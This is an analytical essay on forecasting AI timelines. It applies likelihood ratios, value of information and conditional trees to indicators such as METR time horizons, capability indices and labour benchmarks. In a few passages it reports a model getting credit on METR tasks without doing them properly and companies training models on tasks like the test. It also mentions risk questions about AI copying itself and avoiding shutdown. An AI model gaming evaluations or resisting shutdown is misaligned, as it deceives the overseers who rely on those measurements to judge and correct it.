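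Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. By July 2026 Narayanan called it achievable in the lab, but argued that it wouldn't immediately put people out of work because the main obstacles, such as slow clinical trials, are elsewhere. He and Kapoor had already made this argument in 2025, so they didn't invent it later to defend their view. But the argument means that even dramatic news from the labs can't refute their view until the effects show up in the economy.

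### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability across short and long timelines instead of choosing between them, because informed people continue to disagree. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

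He adds that forecasters known for a single date often have wide distributions. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI, but gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

Forecasters' recent revisions partly support Ord. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reports that several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Forecasts that reverse direction within months probably deserve wide margins. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, so forecasters at the short end of the range have become much more confident since Ord cited Kokotajlo's distribution.

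Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, and he doesn't think uncertainty lets officials plan for whichever date they prefer. He thinks people already working on AI risk should also start projects that take years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

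Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks work aimed at them does more good because fewer people are doing it now, the near future is easier to plan for, and AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon. He also expects this work to be more useful if AI arrives late than work designed for long timelines would be if AI arrived early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had already argued that the usual case for focusing on short timelines, that such work is neglected and early AI is more dangerous, leaves out important considerations on the other side.

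Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, while Ord gives a one in five chance of a somewhat different milestone in that time. At Ord's odds, work that pays off only if AI arrives within five years has to do more than four times as much good when it succeeds as work that pays off only later. At Greenblatt's odds, it only has to do more good than the later work.

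## How to test whether an indicator separates the two views

A measurement that fits one view of AI timelines may fit the rival view just as well. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, warned intelligence analysts about this problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He called evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of competing explanations. A fever, for example, is evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause fevers.

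Heuer taught analysts to draw a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and to ask how well each piece of evidence fits every hypothesis. In one of his examples, from 1993, the United States had bombed Iraq's intelligence headquarters and analysts wondered whether Iraq would retaliate. Saddam Hussein said publicly that he wouldn't. Heuer gave this statement almost no weight, because Saddam would have said the same thing if he had been planning an attack.

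Labels such as "consistent" and "inconsistent" are enough to discard useless evidence, but a forecaster needs probabilities to compare two indicators that both have some value.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster puts 40% on short timelines and 60% on long ones, so her odds are 2 to 3. Her indicator is whether AI will make engineers at the leading AI company more than five times as fast by the end of 2028. She thinks this is 90% likely if short timelines are right and 30% likely if long timelines are right. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If it happens, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Her odds become 6 to 3, and her probability of short timelines rises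 to 67%.

If it doesn't happen, she compares 10% with 70%. The likelihood ratio is one seventh, so her odds fall to 2 to 21 and her probability of short timelines drops to about 9%. She would learn more from the event not happening than from it happening, which is usual when a view requires the event. She could multiply her odds again for a second indicator only if it were independent of the first.

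The rule doesn't determine the 90% and the 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. One reason is that they disagree about how likely a given result is under each view. Someone who thinks coding is unusually easy to automate might expect a fivefold speed-up even if AGI is 20 years away. If they put that chance at 85%, seeing the speed-up would barely change their view. The test can't settle that disagreement, but if both people write down their numbers in advance, neither can decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

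### Value of information

A large likelihood ratio is of little use if the event almost never happens. Suppose the forecaster gives economic growth above 10% next year a 2% chance under short timelines and a 0.1% chance under long ones. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the event would be strong evidence for short timelines. But it almost certainly won't happen under either view, and she would learn very little from its absence.

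Value of information allows for this by asking how much a forecaster expects her uncertainty to fall once she knows the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is largest, at one bit, when p is 50%, and it falls to zero when p reaches 0% or 100%. If the event has probability q, and her forecast would move to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it didn't, then

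value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

For the coding example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At 40%, her uncertainty is 0.971 bits.
2. The event has an overall probability of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%, which is 54%.
3. If it happens, she moves to 67% and has 0.918 bits of uncertainty left. If it doesn't, she moves to 9% and has 0.426 bits left.
4. On average she will have 0.54 × 0.918 + 0.46 × 0.426 = 0.692 bits left, so she expects to lose 0.279 bits.

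This last number is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how uncertain she was to begin with. A forecaster who starts at one in a million has almost no uncertainty to lose. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides it by the entropy of the starting forecast, which is the most that anyone could learn. Here that gives 0.279 ÷ 0.971, or about 29% of the maximum, where 100% would mean learning for certain which view was right.

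| Chance under short / long timelines | Overall chance | Probability of short timelines if it happens | Probability of short timelines if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 54% | 67% | 9% | 29% |
| 95% / 85% | 89% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| 2% / 0.1% | 0.9% | 93% | 40% | 0.8% |

The middle row could describe a popular benchmark whose top score both sides expect to rise next year. If it does, her forecast goes from 40% to 43%, and she is slightly more uncertain because 43% is closer to an even chance. Value of information is an average over both outcomes, so it can't be negative, but a single result can leave someone less sure.

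Short-term questions whose answers help predict a later outcome are hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose questions that would be answered within 30 days and help predict the outcomes of 293 bets on the prediction market Polymarket. They measured how far the market price moved when each answer came in. More capable models proposed more informative questions, but even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than a baseline that used randomly chosen moments.

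Their method has the advantage of using actual changes of mind, while most scores for AI indicators rest on what people say they would think later. Forecasters who publish dated revisions to their timelines and say what caused them, as the AI Futures Project does, leave a similar but much shorter record.

### Value of discrimination

Two people can both learn a lot from an indicator without moving closer to agreement. Suppose Ana puts 70% on short timelines and Ben puts 10%, and both accept the 90% and 30% probabilities from the coding example. If the speed-up happens, Ana moves to 88% and Ben to 25%, so the gap grows from 60 points to about 63. If it doesn't happen, they move to 25% and 2%, and the gap shrinks to 23.

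McCaslin and colleagues measure this with value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in disagreement between two people once they learn the answer to a question. They measure disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. They calculate it before the answer is known and again for each possible answer, then average the results across the answers, weighting each by a compromise between the two people's probabilities for it. The value of discrimination is the starting disagreement minus this average. Dividing it by the starting disagreement gives a percentage, which is about 25% for Ana and Ben. It is negative if the two people expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

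On an ideal question, Ana and Ben disagree about what will happen but agree about what each outcome would imply. Suppose both would move to 80% if some event happened and to 5% if it didn't. Ana must then think the event about 87% likely, and Ben about 7%. They will agree afterwards whatever happens, so the value of discrimination is 100%. The question only moves their disagreement to a nearer event, but that is useful because the event will settle it.

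Real disagreements about AI have been much harder to reduce to one event. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for the project behind *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They spent eight weeks looking for questions, most of them to be answered by 2030, that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

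Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak by this measure, but that doesn't make them weak indicators of timelines. Both groups already thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that.

### The fullest trial of the method

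McCaslin and colleagues tried to produce informative questions systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each one for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Then they asked for events at successive dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise that probability. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of the ones that follow.

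The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding them. Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute's thought, and the team used their judgements and other criteria to shorten the list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. For comparison, they rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

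Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Popular questions tend to be about events that people find interesting in themselves. One asked whether an AI would pass a particular Turing test by 2030. The superforecasters were quite unsure, putting the chance at 43%, but the question scored only 0.27% of the maximum because the answer would hardly have changed their view of extinction.

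The interview questions scored higher, but still low. The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to respond effectively. It averaged 6.34% of the maximum score, and that average depended heavily on one person's answer. The question closest to the timelines debate, whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI) would double every two years until 2030, scored 1.68%.

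Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a few questions, and some of their scores were higher. They gave a score of 14.71% to the question of whether the world would still lack an AI that was both highly capable and aligned (reliably acting as its developers intend) by 2070, but only 0.64% to the revenue question.

These scores don't measure how well an indicator predicts AI timelines, because the participants were forecasting the risk of extinction by 2100. An indicator can help predict timelines but barely help predict extinction. The question of whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.19% with the experts but 0.14% with the superforecasters, who apparently thought an early date would make little difference to the risk. No comparable study of timelines seems to exist. Revenue and coding ability might score much better in one, since they are closer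 to the outcome.

The trial suggests that choosing indicators by instinct can miss informative ones. The team asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to guess which questions the experts would find informative. As a check, it also kept two random questions from those ranked in the bottom half. One of them, about AI systems that buy goods by themselves, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

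A question's wording may also affect the answers. Experts said they would be more worried if AI systems were stopping many people from voting or using their money. In the earlier project, a largely overlapping group said they would be less worried after escalating disasters that killed many people, mostly because they expected society to respond. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader that the different wording might explain the change of direction, but so might the tiny samples of four to six experts per question.

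The raters' own opinions also changed by more than most of the events would have changed them. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or thinking through the scenarios, may have caused this. The raters' scores are therefore better for separating useful questions from useless ones than for ranking the useful ones.

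### How long two trends take to separate

Most indicators of timelines are series of measurements, so a forecaster has to work out when the paths the two views predict will be far enough apart to tell which path the measurements are following. The time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its margin of error. One forecaster might expect the horizon to double every 4 months, and another every 12 months.

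METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Assume that this is a 95% interval, that errors follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, and that METR's next measurement will be about as precise. The time needed for a likelihood ratio of 20 is then:

1. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which is 2.69 doublings. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.69 doublings.
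2. After t months, the fast trend has risen by t/4 doublings and the slow one by t/12. The gap between them is t/6, or one doubling every six months.
3. If the gap is d standard errors wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true trend will be d²/2 on average. For a ratio of 20, d²/2 must equal ln 20, which is about 3.0, so d must be 2.45.
4. The gap must therefore reach 2.45 × 0.69, or 1.68 doublings. This takes about 10 months.

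That assumes everyone knows the starting value exactly. If the first measurement has the same error as the second, the error in the change between them is √2 times as large, or 0.97 doublings. The gap then has to reach 2.38 doublings, which takes about 14 months.

If the only question were which trend was right, a ratio of 20 would move the forecaster from 40% to 93%. But half the time the evidence would be weaker than that, and about one time in nine it would favour the wrong trend. For example, if the horizon started at exactly 20 hours, after 10 months it would reach about 113 hours on the fast trend and 36 on the slow one. A measurement of 80 hours would favour the fast trend by only about 3 to 1.

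The wait is proportional to the measurement error, so halving the error would halve the wait. Some of the error may also cancel out if METR tests both models on the same tasks, because a task set that overstates one model's ability probably overstates the other's. But METR couldn't detect the fast trend without enough tasks that take people 100 hours or more.

The wait depends more on what the second forecaster expects. If she expects a doubling every 7 months instead of every 12, the wait rises from 10 months to about 16, or from 14 months to about 22 if the starting value is uncertain. If she thinks AI will soon do almost any coding task but remain poor at messy work, she may expect the same four-month doubling as the first forecaster, in which case no amount of waiting would separate them on this series.

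### Choosing what to watch

These calculations suggest six things to look for in an indicator:

- One view should require it, so that a failure is very unlikely if that view is right.
- The other view should make it unlikely. Otherwise a success proves nothing, as with the benchmark that both sides expected to rise.
- The two paths should separate early enough for people to act on the result.
- Forecasters should know roughly what value the series will have when the milestone arrives.
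- The measurement error should be known, and small compared with the gap between the two paths.
- Companies shouldn't be able to move the number easily without changing what it is supposed to measure.

The requirement that an indicator give early results conflicts with the other requirements. The experts in the conditional-trees study found questions about 2050 and 2070 far more informative (averaging 5.9% of the maximum score) than questions about 2030 (0.63%). This is partly because later events are closer to the outcome. At the extreme, the indicator and the outcome are effectively the same event, which is why *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* bans questions whose criteria overlap with those of the main one. If a leading AI company dismissed all its programmers because AI had replaced them, that would be very strong evidence that the automated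 coder had arrived, but it would come too late to help predict the arrival.

The AI Futures Project weighed such criteria against each other when it compared its three ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive. By its account, time horizons are easier to measure than coding uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does. It still gives uplift the most weight because it has a clearer end point, even though today's uplift is hard to measure. In a METR study, engineers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4 times in an April 2026 survey, which was probably an overestimate, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

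Converting these doubts into months makes them comparable. Kokotajlo assumes that the extra speed AI provides (uplift minus one) doubles every five months. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 raises the extra speed from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the automated coder instead requires an uplift of 32, as in the project's full model, the wait is only three or four months longer. But if today's uplift could be anything from 1.04 to 4, the arrival date could vary by 31 months.

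The table applies the same reasoning to the other two series. It assumes that horizons double every four months and that revenue grows sixfold a year, in the middle of the range the forecasters used.

| Series | Uncertainty about today's value | Effect on the date | Uncertainty about the value at the milestone | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 months | One month to 100 years | 41 months |
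| Coding uplift | 1.04 to 4 times | 31 months | 20 to 32 times | 3–4 months |
| Revenue | Small, if the reported figures are right | Little | A factor of ten (assumed) | 15 months |

Revenue scores reasonably well in the table, but it is less closely tied to AI's abilities. So far it has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a company can also raise revenue by giving customers a larger share of its chips. Revenue also scores poorly on the first two criteria, since short timelines don't strictly require it to grow and long timelines allow a lot of growth.

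The other two series are easier to distort. Companies can train their models on tasks like the ones in a horizon test, and uplift figures often depend on employees' impressions of their own speed.

The AI Futures Project's preference for uplift still seems right for its milestone, because better measurement could fix uplift's main weakness. A company could require all its engineers to take part in an experiment that times them on real tasks and allows AI on a random half of the tasks. This kind of experiment could not show what length of task an AI must be able to finish before it can replace a programming team.

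## Task horizons and benchmarks: do rising scores show that the missing abilities are arriving?

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence about AI timelines, and most are rising. People who expect long timelines often accept the scores but doubt that the tests cover what AI still lacks, such as judgement and reliability on messy work. A test can help distinguish between short and long timelines only if its scores would stall without those abilities.

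### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed humans with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then had each AI model attempt the same tasks, about eight times each by the account in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally it fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

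p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. In an earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes k about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. If the curve held at the extremes, the model would succeed at least 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less.

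A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can take over ten hours of someone's job. METR bases its times on a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The earlier version of the paper also found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks.

### One series, three doubling times

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
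| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

All but the last row come from January 2026, when METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. A correction to METR's model has since lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. Some well-known models are missing. METR sometimes skips releases because it lacks the capacity to test them all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

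In January METR calculated that the task horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These doubling times differ partly because growth sped up, and the later start dates leave out the slower early years.

The rest comes from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of the earlier GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

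Forecasters have sometimes drawn conclusions from this series too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought a very fast year might bring an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used, and 25 minutes at 80% success. In the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader called the 25 minutes strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, whose curve showed four hours by the end of the year. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours at 80% success in early 2026. The scenario's curve had risen further by then, so the prediction was still wrong, but by months, a much smaller gap than it had looked in August 2025.

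*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the January update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of AI companies' spending on compute. Growth was then about tenfold a year and had not slowed by November 2026, but the predicted period runs through 2027.

### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed humans on five of those and estimated the time for the other 26. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR already described the set as "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report (METR 2026).

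With so few long tasks, one more success can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model could do three of the five longest tasks, each taking 16 hours, and its successor could do four. Using only the curve above, the 50% horizon would jump from about 26 hours to 80. The real effect would be smaller because METR's fit also uses all the other tasks, but the shorter ones provide little information about a model that already passes nearly all of them.

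Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model got credit without doing the task properly. The estimate is lowest when those runs count as failures and highest when they count as successes. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress, so forecasters can't use the estimate to choose between a 2028 forecast and a 2030 one.

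METR replaced the tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, and its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of tasks that models can finish grows about tenfold a year. These figures are in line with Anthropic's projection of tasks lasting days in 2026 and weeks in 2027.

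The more interesting additions are tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the open-ended tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

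A superhuman AI researcher would have to design experiments that other researchers wanted to run, so anyone who expects one in 2027 must expect AI to stop failing at designing evaluations within months. Someone who thinks messy work will lag would expect this to change slowly. The longer task horizons are consistent with both views.

### A steady slope or a bend

Any single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by giving each model one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can compare two models that have never taken the same test if other models' scores link the tests they took.

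Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's overall score hides the gap between its 170 on mathematics and its 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Nobody knows what score an automated coder would get, so a score of 166 is little help in predicting when one will arrive. The rate of increase is more useful. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so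 fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months, which is close to what METR finds.

In Anthropic's version, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The new trend is about 29 points a year. The best score was 166 in September 2026. A steady rise of 15 points a year would bring it to 181 a year later, and a rise of 29 would bring it to 195.

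A steady trend over the next year wouldn't distinguish short timelines from long ones, because even people who expect progress to slow mostly expect that around 2030. An acceleration at the frontier would favour short timelines, since a feedback loop should produce one and few people with long timelines expect it so soon. A clear slowdown would be stronger evidence against short timelines than a steady trend would be against long ones.

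It's still unclear how much of the change in Anthropic's scores is a steeper trend and how much is the single jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a jump alone could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors.

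Scores from more models should settle whether the trend jumped once or bent upward. After a single jump, scores would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas after a bend the gap would keep growing, by nine or ten points a year even at dprkay's gentler slope. Outsiders can't do much more with the present data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

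Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the doubled pace describes scores on well-specified tests. So even a confirmed acceleration wouldn't refute people who expect progress on messy work to lag.

### From almost nothing to full marks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

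Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The benchmark tests how efficiently an AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, Astra had scored 99.9% with software designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral software, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

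Such leaps can happen even when AI progress is steady. Scores on a single test tend to follow an S-curve as models' general ability rises. If most of the problems are about equally hard, the curve is steep, and steady progress takes scores from nearly zero to nearly 100% in a short time. At 15 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by about 17 points in the 14 months that FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted.

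These results are mostly compatible with the long-timelines view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure of capability may rise, and people who expect AI to lag at messy work would expect it to improve at mathematics first, since computers can check so many of the answers. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the view less well. One of Wiblin's reasons for a possible delay was the worry that AI can't learn from a few examples, and Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, which should weaken that worry somewhat. But the foundation notes that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, whereas a new employee has to learn in a workplace where the rules are unwritten and other people keep changing things.

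The first test was informative for about 14 months and the second for about six. Outside those periods, scores are too close to zero to show how near success is, or too close to 100% to show further progress. So METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful is good evidence about November 2026 but poor evidence about 2028.

Faulty tests shorten the window further. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 when it built Time Horizon 1.1, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, fixed errors in 42% of the problems.

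Benchmark errors can also make progress appear to stall. In August 2025, another commenter on tdo's page objected that models scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, when *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month. OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, more than enough to explain the ten-point shortfall.

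### Tests that should stall if only tidy work improves

For the coming year, the most useful tests are those on which the best AI scores low but above zero, and which require something that tidy benchmarks leave out.

**Reliable success.** The 80% horizon is stricter than the 50% one, but the two have risen together on METR's tasks. Reliability seems to fall off more on real work. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI says that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which would put its 50% horizon at a couple of hours. Its 80% horizon is perhaps a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a fifth on METR's original tasks.

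If horizons on METR's tasks and on real work both double every four months, a fixed 33-fold gap puts real work 20 months behind. That could push a 2027 forecast to 2029, but not to the 2040s. Naam's stronger argument is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, so the gap widens and the delay increases every year. If the 80% horizon on real tasks only doubled in 2027 while METR's rose tenfold, that would be good evidence for long timelines.

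In July 2025 METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. Astra has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task. Anthropic claims 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the newer OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The two versions of the test differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable.

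Astra's figure also includes partial credit, which hides failures to complete the whole job. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time would have an average partial score of 90%, but it would finish the whole job correctly only 35% of the time if its errors were independent. An employer would care about the 35%, so a score for full completion is the better indicator. That score should stay low if AI keeps making occasional mistakes that it fails to notice.

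*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values the work at more than $140,000. The average project is worth about $580 and represents about 25 hours of work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. According to Scale Labs, three evaluators judge each project, the majority decides, and the agreement rate is 94.4%.

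When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Decoder reports that about eight months later Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, roughly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The evaluators could score only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

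This is the best of the four for tracking progress, because the score is no longer at the bottom of the scale and is still far from the top. It would reach about 37% by June 2027 if it continued in a straight line, or about 80% if it followed an S-curve at the same pace. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path it is on, so the next result will be unusually informative.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because many of the projects are visual and an AI that can't edit video might still automate AI research. The index is therefore a better test of forecasts of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work than of forecasts of an automated coder.

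Epoch AI ran a test closer to a job, giving six models real tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

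**Running a business** combines all these demands over months, and customers decide whether it succeeds. The evidence is still a few cases such as the Stockholm café, with no matching human-run café for comparison. Long games are a cheaper substitute. *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that GPT-6 Astra got further in a 141-hour Minecraft test than any previous AI, but then an explosion destroyed its possessions and it spent several hours farming potatoes. One run proves very little, but repeated runs with a planned setback would show whether AI is getting better at recovering, which shop managers regularly have to do.

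The expectations below are inferences from the two views. The long-timelines column covers only people who expect AI to lag on messy work, because most of these numbers could rise under the other versions of that view.

| Measure | Latest value | Short timelines, over the next year | Long timelines, over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks | About 4 hours, early 2026 | Rises about tenfold | May rise just as fast |
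| 80% horizon on real research tasks | 9 minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI (Naam) | Rises about tenfold, to between 1.5 and 3 hours | Doubles once or twice |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR would use | None, November 2026 | Several, and most of them if a superhuman researcher arrives | Few or none |
| Computer tasks, full completion | No current figure; 72.6% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 | Comes close to the partial-credit score | Stays well below it |
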